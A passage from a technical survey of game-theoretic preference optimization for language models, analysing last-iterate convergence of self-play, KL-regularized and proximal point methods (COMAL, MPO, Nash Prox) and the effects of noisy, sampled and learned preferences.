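A linear rate for each game doesn't imply a single rate that holds for all games. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that, with a constant step size, the final policy's gap has no bound that depends only on the numbers of actions and rounds and tends to zero as the rounds increase. Their counterexample is a family of games, indexed by $\delta$, with two actions per player. Each game has a unique equilibrium, in which one player uses one of the actions with probability $\delta/(1+\delta)$. After $1/\delta$ rounds, the gap is still above a positive constant that doesn't depend on $\delta$.

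A preference game with two responses can't behave like this. From a uniform start, the log-probability ratio grows by $\eta$ times the margin each round, and the gap after $t$ rounds is at most about $0.6/(\eta t)$ whatever the margin. The behavior can occur with three responses. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ and $c$ beats $a$, each 90% of the time, while $b$ beats $c$ only 50.1% of the time. The von Neumann winner then gives $a$ a probability of 0.00125 and splits the rest evenly between $b$ and $c$.

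In a small-step approximation with a uniform start and $\eta = 0.1$, response $c$ gains at first and $a$ nearly disappears. The gap falls below 0.002 within about 250 rounds and stays there for thousands of rounds while $b$ slowly catches up with $c$. Around round 19,000, $b$ overtakes $c$ and $a$ becomes the best reply, but the probability of $a$ has by then dropped to about $e^{-320}$ and needs roughly another 19,000 rounds to recover. During that time $b$ keeps gaining, and the gap climbs to about 0.6, which means $a$ would beat the policy 80% of the time. Training for twice as long would therefore give a much worse policy than stopping between rounds 250 and 19,000.

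This game has a unique winner with full support, so all the linear-rate theorems apply to it. They are consistent with the result of Cai and colleagues because the theorems fix the game and then let the number of rounds grow, while Cai and colleagues fix the number of rounds and then choose the game. As the margin between $b$ and $c$ shrinks, so does $p_{\min}$, and the guaranteed burn-in time grows at least like $1/p_{\min}^6$.

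For the same reason, one entry in Chen and colleagues' comparison of algorithms can mislead. They list the number of rounds needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ as $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)$ for EGPO and $\tilde O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ for the optimistic update. By their own definition, $\tilde O$ hides only logarithmic factors. The second entry also leaves out the burn-in time and the factor $1/(\eta^2p_{\min}^3C_P^2)$, neither of which is logarithmic. With 1,000 responses, $p_{\min}$ is at most 0.001, so the logarithm has a coefficient of at least a billion, apart from the numerical constant. The extragradient bound with the larger step size guarantees a gap of 0.01 in 18,000 steps for every such game. The logarithmic bound becomes the better one only for gaps far too small to matter. (The same comparison credits ONPO with an average-policy guarantee alone, although its exact update is the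 one in the row with the logarithm.)

Cai and colleagues attribute the slowness to the algorithm's failure to forget past payoffs. The policy depends on the sum of all past payoffs, weighted equally, so a response that did badly for a long time must do well for equally long before it regains probability. Optimistic gradient descent–ascent, a related algorithm that updates the probabilities directly, does forget past payoffs. Its final gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, with constants that depend only on the size of the game and its payoffs, and Wei and colleagues prove a linear rate for it without assuming a unique equilibrium. But it has to project each new policy back onto the set of probability distributions, which Chen and colleagues consider unworkable for neural networks.

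A KL penalty is another way to reduce the influence of early payoffs over time, because it pulls the policy towards the reference. It also keeps every log-probability within about $1/\tau$ of the reference's, so with $\tau = 0.01$ and a uniform reference, $a$ could not drop much below $e^{-100}$ in the three-response game. This is why the regularized methods have final-policy bounds that apply to every game of a given size.

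## Moving the reference policy towards the unregularized equilibrium

The bias of the regularized game is zero only when the reference policy is a von Neumann winner. Proximal point methods therefore solve the regularized game, make its equilibrium the new reference, and repeat with the same penalty $\tau$. If every stage is solved exactly, the KL divergence from a winner never rises. The final policy then converges to a winner, provided some winner gives positive probability to every response the starting model can give. Two methods for language models, COMAL and MPO, follow this scheme. The published guarantees for the final policy give no usable rate in the unregularized game, and a three-response example below shows that no single rate can hold for all games. A third method, Nash Prox, uses the same scheme to solve the regularized game instead.

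### Why each stage brings the policy closer

Let $\pi_k$ be the reference in one stage and $\pi_{k+1}$ the regularized equilibrium that the stage finds. The equilibrium condition is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_k(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(A\pi_{k+1})_y}{\tau}\right).$$

This is a plain self-play update with step size $1/\tau$, except that it uses the payoffs against the new policy instead of the old one. For any von Neumann winner $\pi^*$, substituting the condition into the KL divergence gives

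$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k) = -\frac1\tau\,\pi^{*\top}A\pi_{k+1} + \log Z_k ,$$

where $Z_k$ is the normalizing constant. A winner never has a negative margin, so the first term on the right is at most zero. The derivation of the bias showed that $\log Z_k = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k).$$

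In plain self-play, the policy drifts outward because $\log Z$ is never negative, but here $\log Z$ is never positive. The argument works for every $\tau > 0$, and Liu and colleagues note that $\tau$ can change from stage to stage.

The table shows exact stages in the running example with $\tau = 0.1$. A method with a fixed reference stops at the second row.

| Stages completed | Policy | KL divergence from the winner | Duality gap |
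|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | 0.1220 | 0.280 |
| 1 | (0.275, 0.280, 0.445) | 0.0211 | 0.059 |
| 2 | (0.359, 0.239, 0.402) | 0.0042 | 0.050 |
| 3 | (0.380, 0.258, 0.362) | 0.0008 | 0.014 |
| 4 | (0.370, 0.274, 0.356) | 0.0001 | 0.012 |

A linear approximation near the winner suggests that each stage divides the divergence by about $1 + 0.044/\tau^2$. This factor is 5.4 for $\tau = 0.1$, 437 for $\tau = 0.01$ and only 1.04 for $\tau = 1$. A weaker penalty needs fewer stages, but each stage is harder to solve.

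### Why the bias disappears at a fixed penalty

The formula for the bias, applied to one stage, is

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_{k+1}) = 2\tau\left[\max_y\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y)}{\pi_k(y)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)\right].$$

The bias therefore depends on how far the policy moved during the stage. Summing the divergence inequality over all stages shows that the moves $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$ add up to at most $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$, so they shrink to zero. The penalty is as strong as before, but it pulls towards a policy that is already nearly an unregularized equilibrium.

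The same formula gives a rate for the average of the policies at the end of each stage. Summed over $K$ stages, the log-ratios telescope, and

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar\pi_K) \;\le\; \frac{2\tau}{K}\,\max_y\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

For $K = 1$ this is the earlier bound on the bias. Either using ten stages or dividing $\tau$ by ten reduces the bound by a factor of ten. With mirror descent as the solver, ten stages take about ten times as many updates as one stage, whereas dividing $\tau$ by ten takes about a hundred times as many.

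The final policy's duality gap is harder to bound because a step that is small in KL divergence can still greatly change the log-probability of a very rare response. That response may be the one that beats the policy.

### COMAL

COMAL starts with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference policy, uses mirror descent to solve the game regularized towards it, replaces the reference with the solution, and repeats. Liu and colleagues take this scheme from Nemirovski's conceptual prox-method, an older method for zero-sum games. They call COMAL a meta-algorithm because other solvers can replace mirror descent, and they use INPO as the solver in their language-model experiments.

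Theorem 1 assumes exact stages and a von Neumann winner that gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the starting model can give. The divergence from that winner then never rises, and the policies converge to a von Neumann winner. The proof has three parts:

- Since the divergence stays bounded, no response's probability can fall below a fixed positive level.
- Since the moves shrink to zero, any limit point of the policies reproduces itself in a further stage. All responses then have equal margins against it, and these margins are zero because a policy ties with itself, so the limit point is a winner.
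- The divergence from this particular winner also never rises, and it gets arbitrarily close to zero along part of the sequence, so the whole sequence converges to it.

A small game illustrates the purpose of the support assumption. Suppose $a$ ties with $b$ and beats $d$ 60% of the time, while $d$ beats $b$ 90% of the time. Always answering $a$ is a von Neumann winner. Every stage also leaves an even mixture of $a$ and $b$, with no probability on $d$, unchanged, even though $d$ beats this mixture 65% of the time. A run that starts with some probability on $d$ never reaches the mixture exactly, but a proof still has to rule out convergence to it.

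For text, the assumption looks stronger than the bound on log-ratios in INPO's theorem, although Liu and colleagues call it mild and much weaker than that bound. A language model gives every string a positive probability, so the assumption amounts to requiring full support, and a single gibberish response is enough to violate it. INPO's bound, by contrast, holds automatically for exact updates that start from the reference.

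The theorem gives no convergence rate, which is common for methods of this kind. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same monotone decrease for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, such as poker, again assuming an equilibrium that gives every option positive probability. It compares five methods with a moving reference and attributes a rate to only one, Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent.

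No convergence rate could hold for all games of a given size. In the earlier three-response game where $b$ beats $c$ only 50.1% of the time, the unique winner uses all three responses, so Theorem 1 applies. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform start, exact stages bring the gap below 0.01 by the third stage and keep it there until about stage 100, when $a$ has a probability of about $e^{-97}$. As $b$ overtakes $c$, the gap climbs to about 0.36 near stage 200, where $a$ would beat the policy 68% of the time. Halving the margin between $b$ and $c$ roughly doubles the delay before this rise and leaves the peak about as high. So for any large number of stages, some game has a gap of about 0.36 after that many stages.

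The cause is the same one that slowed optimistic updates in this game. Up to normalization, the log-probabilities after $K$ stages are the initial log-probabilities plus $1/\tau$ times the sum of all stage payoffs. Moving the reference therefore loses the forgetting of past payoffs that a fixed reference provides.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang and colleagues use magnetic mirror descent inside each stage. Its update is

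$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\Big[\pi^\top A\pi_t - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)\Big].$$

The reference policy is the "magnet". Solving the problem is equivalent to ordinary mirror descent in the regularized game with step size $\eta/(1+\eta\tau)$, as Wang and colleagues also state. The linear rate from Sokota and colleagues requires $\eta \le 4\tau$ in a preference game. Under this condition, each update divides the divergence from the stage's equilibrium by $1+\eta\tau$, which matches the rate Nan and colleagues prove.

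Across stages, Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence from the nearest von Neumann winner falls strictly until the policy is a winner, and conclude that the policies converge to one. They describe the equilibrium of the unregularized game as unique, but it is not always unique, and their appendix proves uniqueness only with the KL penalty. This mistake does little harm here, because the argument across stages measures the distance to a set of winners. More seriously, they do not assume equal support. Their proof takes a maximum over a set that includes policies from which a stage makes no progress, like the mixture of $a$ and $b$ above, so it does not establish a minimum amount of progress per stage. The proof may be repairable, because $d$ keeps gaining probability near such a mixture.

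In practice it is hard to tell when a stage has reached its equilibrium, so MPO replaces the reference policy every $T_k$ updates. Wang and colleagues also state a convergence theorem for this version, but they prove it by letting $T_k$ go to infinity, so every stage is again solved exactly.

The algorithm as implemented also differs from the theory in a way that matters more. To save memory, it uses the frozen reference as the opponent throughout a stage, instead of the current policy. With exact updates, the policy at any point of the stage is then

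$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_k(y)\,\exp\big(s\,(A\pi_k)_y\big), \qquad 0 < s \le \frac1\tau ,$$

with $s$ growing towards $1/\tau$ as the stage goes on. This is a plain self-play update with step size $s$. If the winner uses every response, each stage therefore moves the policy away from it, however long or short the stage is. In the running example with $\tau = 0.1$, a long stage leads from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ to $(0.041, 0.207, 0.752)$, and the divergence from the winner rises from 0.122 to 0.603. The true regularized equilibrium would have reduced it to 0.021. MPO's convergence theorems do not cover this version.

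### The rate of MPO in the unregularized game

Two papers that share three authors give different convergence results for MPO in their comparison tables. Zhou and colleagues list it as converging to the original equilibrium only asymptotically, with no bound on the number of iterations. Chen and colleagues list $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ steps for a gap of $\varepsilon$.

The second entry probably comes from an appendix theorem by Wang and colleagues for approximately solved stages, which gives a gap of order $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ stages. The table does not show that the constants depend on the game. More importantly, the proof uses half the squared Euclidean distance instead of KL divergence. The theorem also assumes that the function defining the distance is smooth, but the entropy function behind KL divergence isn't smooth near the boundary, where probabilities approach zero.

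A $1/\sqrt N$ rate for Euclidean distance is plausible, and it has a short proof when each stage is solved exactly. The squared lengths of the moves sum to at most the squared distance between the starting policy and a winner, which is at most 2. Each move is at most as long as the one before it, a standard property of the Euclidean proximal point method. The $N$th move therefore has length at most $\sqrt{2/N}$, and the equilibrium condition then bounds the gap by $4\tau/\sqrt N$.

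KL divergence lacks the second property. This matters in the three-response game, where the moves become tiny for a hundred stages and then grow again. So the final policy of the KL version has no $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ guarantee that holds for all games, and Zhou and colleagues' entry is the correct one for MPO as a KL method.

| What converges | Towards | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Updates within a stage, KL | The stage's regularized equilibrium | Divergence divided by up to 1 + 4τ² per update |
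| Average over K exact stages, KL | A von Neumann winner | Gap at most 2τ log n / K from a uniform start |
| Final exact stage, KL | A von Neumann winner, under equal support | No rate that holds for all games |
| Final exact stage, Euclidean | A von Neumann winner | Gap at most 4τ/√K |

The linear rate that Wang and colleagues claim is the one in the first row. Exact stages also converge linearly once the policy is close to the winner, as in the running example, if the game has a unique winner that gives every response positive probability, but the time it takes to get close depends on the game.

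### Nash Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues apply the proximal point idea to a different problem. Their target is the regularized equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$, so the original reference never moves. Each stage adds a second KL penalty towards the policy from the previous stage, and $\pi_{k+1}$ is the equilibrium of the game with payoff

$$J_\tau(\pi,\pi') - \frac{\tau}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) + \frac{\tau}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_k),$$

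where $\lambda$ is the step size of the method. The two penalties combine into one of strength $\tau(1+1/\lambda)$, centered on a geometric mixture of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_k$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined penalty is 0.11, eleven times the original.

This is the implicit update that Cen and colleagues described as ideal but impractical, with step size $\lambda/(\tau(1+\lambda))$. Solving a stage exactly divides the divergence from $\pi^*_\tau$ by at least $1+\lambda$. Extragradient methods approximate the stage's solution with two updates, and Nash Prox does so with many small gradient steps.

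The stronger inner penalty removes a condition on $\tau$. Tiapkin and colleagues first analyze policy gradient self-play without the second penalty, and their proof requires $\tau m \ge G^2$, where $G$ limits how fast the policy changes with its parameters and $m$ measures how reliably a large shortfall produces a large gradient. The proof needs this condition because each step also changes the opponent, which shifts the best reply, and the shift is larger when the penalty is weaker. Within a proximal stage, the combined penalty replaces $\tau$, and a small enough $\lambda$ makes it strong enough for the proof. This gives a final-policy guarantee for some parameterized policies at any $\tau$ up to 1. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary. For tabular policies, mirror descent with small enough steps doesn't need the condition.

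*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* offers some separate support for the second penalty. As far as its authors know, exponential convergence under arbitrary preferences requires a pull towards the current policy.

The practical algorithm keeps three models: the current policy $\pi_\theta$, the fixed reference, and a slowly changing target $\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ in place of $\pi_k$. It samples two responses $y$ and $y'$ from the current policy and takes a gradient step on

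$$\left(\ell(y) - \ell(y') - \frac{p - \tfrac12}{\tau(1+1/\lambda)}\right)^2, \qquad \ell(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y) - \frac{\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \log\pi_{\mathrm{tgt}}(y)}{1+\lambda},$$

where $p$ estimates the probability that $y$ beats $y'$. This is the online IPO loss with the mixture as its reference.

### How inner errors accumulate

No stage is solved exactly. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors from a short inner loop accumulate over the run, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty (2026)* makes the same criticism of the policy gradient version of Nash-MD. How badly the errors accumulate depends on whether the original reference stays fixed.

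With a fixed reference, each stage shrinks the effect of earlier errors along with the rest of the divergence. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_k) \;\le\; \Big(1+\frac\lambda2\Big)^{-k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_0) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{\tau^2},$$

so the errors only add a floor. At the exact solution of a stage, all responses have the same net cost (penalty minus margin), and $\varepsilon$ is the square of the largest remaining deviation from a common value. If the net costs agree to within ±0.01, the floor is 0.02 for $\tau = 0.1$ but 2 for $\tau = 0.01$.

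When the reference policy moves, errors from earlier stages have no guaranteed rate of decay. If the policy returned by stage $k$ has log-probabilities within $\varepsilon_k$ of the exact ones, the divergence from the winner can be up to $\varepsilon_k$ higher than after an exact stage. Over the run, these increases can add up to $\sum_k \varepsilon_k$. Each stage makes less progress as the policy approaches a winner, so a constant error per stage eventually exceeds that progress.

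Liu and colleagues therefore require increasingly accurate stages. Their Theorem 3 proves convergence if the divergence between the exact and the returned policy in stage $t$ is at most $c_1^2/(9t^4)$. The constant $c_1$ is exponentially small in $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the winner's smallest probability. In the running example, the tolerance for the first stage is about $10^{-24}$. Because the inner solver converges linearly, their own rate for $\tau = 0.1$ guarantees this tolerance after about 5,300 updates. But for 1,000 responses, even the faster rate of Nan and colleagues guarantees the required tolerance only after at least 350 million updates per stage. Much of this comes from loose constants. The theorem shows that shrinking errors are sufficient, but not how accurate a stage should be in practice.

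### When to change the reference

Changing the reference too early undoes the benefit. At the start of a stage the policy equals the reference, so the penalty has no effect on the first update. Changing the reference after every update is therefore plain self-play, which spirals outward. In the running example with $\tau = 0.1$ and Liu and colleagues' step size of 0.3, a linear approximation near the winner suggests that stages of up to ten updates move the policy outward and longer stages move it inward. The most efficient length is about 60 updates. Much longer stages waste updates approaching an equilibrium that changes in the next stage.

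Nobody can compute these lengths for a language model, and the three methods differ in how they decide when to replace the reference policy. In their language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced it when training began "to converge or overfit". This was after 12 iterations, when progress had slowed, and they also made the later steps smaller. But overfitting or a low learning rate can also cause a plateau, so a plateau does not show that the policy has reached the regularized equilibrium. Wang and colleagues avoid this judgment by replacing the reference at a fixed interval, but the right interval depends on the game and the step size.

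Tiapkin and colleagues replace abrupt changes with a moving average. After every gradient step, the target's parameters move a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards the current policy's, which corresponds to stages of roughly $1/\kappa$ steps. They found that reducing $\kappa$ during training helped, which makes the stages longer as the policy settles. For a table of probabilities, averaging the parameters gives a geometric mixture of the two policies, but for a neural network it is only a heuristic.

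Their error measure also suggests a more direct test: sample responses, estimate each one's net cost, and change the reference once the costs are nearly equal. The test would need accurate win rates and could miss a strong response that the policy almost never gives.

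## Noisy preferences, limited samples and neural policies

Most of the guarantees so far assume exact updates. In practice, training estimates win rates from a limited number of comparisons and updates a neural network whose weights affect all responses at once. Noise doesn't prevent the final policy from converging, but it greatly increases the data needed, especially when the KL penalty is weak. Responses that are never sampled are a bigger problem, because optimization can't reveal how good they are. For neural policies, the published final-policy guarantees depend on conditions that the papers verify only for much simpler models.

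### Noise and the strength of the penalty

Zhou and colleagues extend the theorem for EGPO, their extragradient method, to noisy measurements. Each measured win rate contains an independent error that averages to zero and has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The part of the bound that depends on the starting policy still decays exponentially. But the bound on the expected regularized gap now levels off at

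$$\left(\frac{8n^2}{\tau^2}+\frac{16}{\eta\tau}\right)\sigma^2\log(3n).$$

A single comparison has $\sigma^2 = 1/4$, and averaging $m$ independent comparisons reduces this to $1/(4m)$. The table shows how many comparisons per response each measurement needs to bring the floor down to 0.1, for ten responses and the largest step size the theorem allows. The last column uses the sharper conversion from divergence to regularized gap derived earlier, which removes the factor $n^2$.

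| τ | Bound on the bias, 2τ log n | Comparisons per response, theorem as printed | With the sharper conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 710,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 68 million | 460,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0046 | 6.8 billion | 20 million |

Dividing $\tau$ by ten makes the bound on the bias ten times smaller and the stated noise floor about a hundred times larger. A trainer who weakens the penalty to get closer to a von Neumann winner therefore needs more data.

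The printed floor is too pessimistic about small steps, though. It rises as $\eta$ shrinks, whereas small steps ought to help, because errors from many rounds then partly cancel. Ordinary mirror descent shows this with a short calculation. Let $\pi^\circ_{t+1}$ be the policy an exact step would produce. An error $\varepsilon_y$ in the margin of response $y$ multiplies its probability by $e^{\eta\varepsilon_y}$ before rescaling, so

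$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi^\circ_{t+1}) - \eta\sum_y\pi^*_\tau(y)\,\varepsilon_y + \log\sum_y\pi^\circ_{t+1}(y)\,e^{\eta\varepsilon_y}.$$

The middle term averages to zero. For errors of this kind, the average of $e^{\eta\varepsilon_y}$ is at most $e^{\eta^2\sigma^2/2}$, so by Jensen's inequality the last term averages at most $\eta^2\sigma^2/2$. Combining this with the linear rate that Nan and colleagues prove for exact steps gives

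$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \;\le\; (1-\eta\tau)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_0) + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\tau}.$$

This floor is proportional to the step size, so a trainer can lower it as far as needed by taking smaller steps over more rounds. If each round compares every response once with a fresh draw from the policy, keeping the plain duality gap within 0.1 of the equilibrium's, on average, takes about 38,000 rounds at $\tau = 0.1$ and 5 million at $\tau = 0.01$. With exact payoffs, it takes only 177 and 23,000 rounds, respectively.

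Reaching a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ in the unregularized game requires a penalty proportional to $\varepsilon$ and a divergence proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The number of noisy rounds then grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 responses and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 140 million rounds, compared with 164,000 for exact mirror descent.

### One comparison at a time

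A language model trainer cannot compare every response in every round. It typically draws two responses to a prompt and has a judge pick the better one. Game theorists call this bandit feedback. To estimate all the win rates without bias from one such comparison, an algorithm divides the result by the drawn response's probability and assigns zero to all the others. A response with probability 0.001 then has an estimated win rate of either 0 or 1,000. The variance grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so no fixed $\sigma^2$ bounds it.

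*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who learn separately under this feedback. Each player sees its own action and the result, but never the opponent's action. No algorithm can guarantee in every game that the gap of the policies played in round $t$ shrinks faster than $t^{-1/4}$ in root mean square, or faster than $t^{-1/3}$ in mean. The gap of the average policy can still shrink at the rate $t^{-1/2}$.

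The proof uses games with two actions per player. One player's equilibrium policy is always an even mixture, against which the other player's two actions do equally well. The other player's equilibrium depends on a small unknown number $\varepsilon$, and this player can learn about $\varepsilon$ only while the opponent deviates from the even mixture. If the deviation in round $s$ is $\delta_s$, the information after $t$ rounds is of order $\sum_{s\le t}(\delta_s\varepsilon)^2$. The deviations must shrink for play to converge, which slows the learning. When $\delta_s$ shrinks like $s^{-1/4}$, the sum reaches a constant only if $\varepsilon$ is at least of order $t^{-1/4}$, so the player cannot detect smaller values.

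The same paper reaches the $t^{-1/4}$ rate with a regularized mirror descent similar to Nash-MD, but only near a horizon chosen in advance. For 1,000 actions per player, its bound on the root-mean-square gap falls to 0.1 after about 1.2 trillion rounds. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) presents a later algorithm that achieves the rate at every round with high probability, up to a logarithmic factor. It replaces the KL divergence with one based on the log-barrier $-\sum_y\log\pi(y)$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. Under the matching measure of distance, even the estimate for a very rare action stays bounded. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues don't compute the constants, which they expect to be high in theory.

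This lower bound does not apply to self-play training, because the trainer draws both responses and so knows which entry of the preference matrix each comparison samples. *The Harder Path* notes that observing the opponent's actions would allow a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. The hard games are also not preference games, because they give one player an advantage when both choose the same response, which would be a tie in a preference game.

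Hait and colleagues prove that rate, and they name preference learning as a case where it applies. Their algorithm works in phases that double in length. At the end of each phase it averages the comparisons for every pair of responses, solves the estimated game with a log-barrier added, and samples from the solution throughout the next phase. With probability at least $1-p$, the gap in every round $t$ is at most of order

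$$n^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(n\log t/p)}{t}} .$$

The log-barrier keeps the algorithm sampling bad responses, which is necessary. Suppose $a$ always beats $b$ and ties with $c$, while $b$ beats $c$ by a tiny unknown margin. Always answering $a$ is a von Neumann winner and always answering $c$ is not, but only comparisons between $b$ and $c$ reveal the difference. An algorithm that discards $b$ because it loses to $a$ would never collect those comparisons.

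The factor $n^2$ makes the guarantee weak for large games. Hait and colleagues also analyze a naive method that mixes the best current estimate with uniform exploration, and its gap is of order $n^{1/2}t^{-1/4}$. The $n^2$ bound shrinks faster with $t$ but, ignoring constants and logarithms, becomes the smaller of the two only after $n^6$ rounds, or $10^{18}$ for 1,000 responses. They suspect that $n^2$ is not optimal. Their experiments support this, since their algorithm beat the naive one within 10 million rounds on two security games, of sizes 61 by 21 and 39 by 35.

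A trainer can also avoid the tension between learning and playing well. The results above require a good policy in every round, which matters if users receive the sampled responses. Users don't need to see these responses during training, so the trainer can choose the most informative comparisons and compute a policy at the end.

### Errors in the judge

How good is a policy computed from an estimated preference matrix? Let $\hat A$ be the estimate and $A$ the truth, and suppose no entry is off by more than $\delta$. Against any policy $\pi$, each response's true margin $(A\pi)_y$ is an average of entries, so it differs from $(\hat A\pi)_y$ by at most $\delta$. The gap is twice the largest margin, hence

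$$\mathrm{gap}_A(\pi) \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}_{\hat A}(\pi) + 2\delta .$$

For an exact von Neumann winner of the estimated game, this gives the $2\delta$ bound mentioned earlier. The constant is tight. If the model predicts a tie between two responses but people prefer the first by a margin of $\delta$, the policy that always gives the second is a von Neumann winner of the estimated game and has a true duality gap of $2\delta$.

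For 1,000 responses there are 499,500 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,400 comparisons per pair put all the estimates within 0.05 of the true values with 95% probability. This makes 1.7 billion comparisons in total and guarantees a gap of at most 0.1. This simple method has a far better guarantee than the one for separate learners, and it needs no penalty.

The same inequality limits every theorem in the earlier sections when the preferences come from a learned model. If the model's probabilities are off by as much as 0.1, a policy with no gap in the training game may in reality lose 60% of its comparisons with some response. More optimization cannot reduce this error. Benchmark accuracy doesn't bound it either, because a model can pick the right winner and still misstate the probability. The maximum also includes responses unlike any in the benchmark. Ye and colleagues trained a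 preference model from LLaMA3-8B that was right on 98.9% of ordinary chat comparisons but only 65.2% of difficult ones.

A KL penalty makes the regularized gap less sensitive to small errors. Let $\hat\pi$ be the regularized equilibrium of $\hat A$. In the estimated game, an opponent $\pi'$ loses exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\hat\pi)$ by deviating from it. Errors in the matrix can give back at most $\delta\|\pi'-\hat\pi\|_1$, because by skew-symmetry they cancel when $\hat\pi$ plays itself. With Pinsker's inequality, the opponent's true payoff is at most

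$$\delta\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\hat\pi)} - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\delta^2}{2\tau},$$

so the true regularized gap is at most $\delta^2/\tau$. This is a simple case of the quadratic bound from Lee and colleagues described earlier. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.1$ it gives 0.025, a quarter of $2\delta$. At $\tau = 0.01$ it gives 0.25, and the linear bound, which also holds for the regularized gap, is better.

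### Learning the preferences during training

Nobody can estimate every pair separately for a language model, so learning theory assumes that comparisons of some responses carry information about others. Ye and colleagues assume a finite class $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate preference functions that contains the true one. In their offline method, the data are $N$ comparisons collected in advance. The method fits a model by maximum likelihood, keeps every candidate that nearly agrees with it on the data, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over these candidates and all opponents. With probability at least $1-p$, the regularized gap is at most

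$$8\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal{P}|/p)}{N}} .$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is large if a candidate can fit the data well and still be badly wrong about how the regularized equilibrium fares against some opponent. With $C = 1$ and $\log(|\mathcal{P}|/p) = 100$, a gap of 0.1 requires 1.3 million comparisons, and this number grows in proportion to $C$. The penalty does not appear in the formula, but it matters indirectly because a weak penalty allows the equilibrium to move away from the data.

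Ye and colleagues think $C$ is probably enormous for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, two sizes of the same model, using 15,000 prompts. This evidence is indirect because $C$ depends on errors in predicted preferences, not on the probabilities of responses. $C$ could stay moderate despite a large divergence if a judge that is right about the sampled responses is also right about similar unsampled ones.

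An online learner can collect the comparisons it lacks, provided it looks for them. Nan and colleagues show that INPO, which samples only from its current policy, can fail to do so. They construct a game in which INPO with $b$ samples per round has, with probability at least $1-p$, a regularized gap above a fixed constant in all of the first $T$ rounds whenever

$$4b(T+1) \;\le\; p\,e^{1/(4\tau)} .$$

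At $\tau = 0.1$ this is harmless. At $\tau = 0.01$ and $p = 0.05$, the failure can last for about 900 million samples. At $\tau\approx0.0017$, the penalty in INPO's main experiments, it can last for more than $10^{61}$. The number of steps needed by exact mirror descent, the update that INPO imitates, grows only like $1/\tau^2$. The exponential growth comes from sampling, because when the policy almost never gives an important response, the comparisons contain no evidence that the response would beat the policy.

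Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) adds a second policy that seeks out responses on which the data still allow large disagreement. A term in the loss keeps each new policy close to the last one. ENPO has regret of order $\sqrt T$, with no exponential dependence on $1/\tau$. It outputs either the mixture of all policies or the checkpoint with the smallest duality gap, though the trainer would have to identify that checkpoint.

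The rate looks much worse when measured in comparisons instead of rounds. Round $t$ uses about $t^3$ comparisons, so $T$ rounds use about $T^4/4$, while the bound on the average policy's gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the number of comparisons.

A variant called BENPO achieves a faster rate under a stronger computational assumption, access to a minimax oracle that solves any candidate game exactly. The regularized gaps of its policies sum to at most order $\log T/\tau$ over $T$ rounds, so a randomly chosen checkpoint has an expected gap of at most order $\log T/(\tau T)$. Ye and colleagues' online algorithm also needs such an oracle. Nan and colleagues report its regret as order $\sqrt T$, again without exponential dependence on the penalty.

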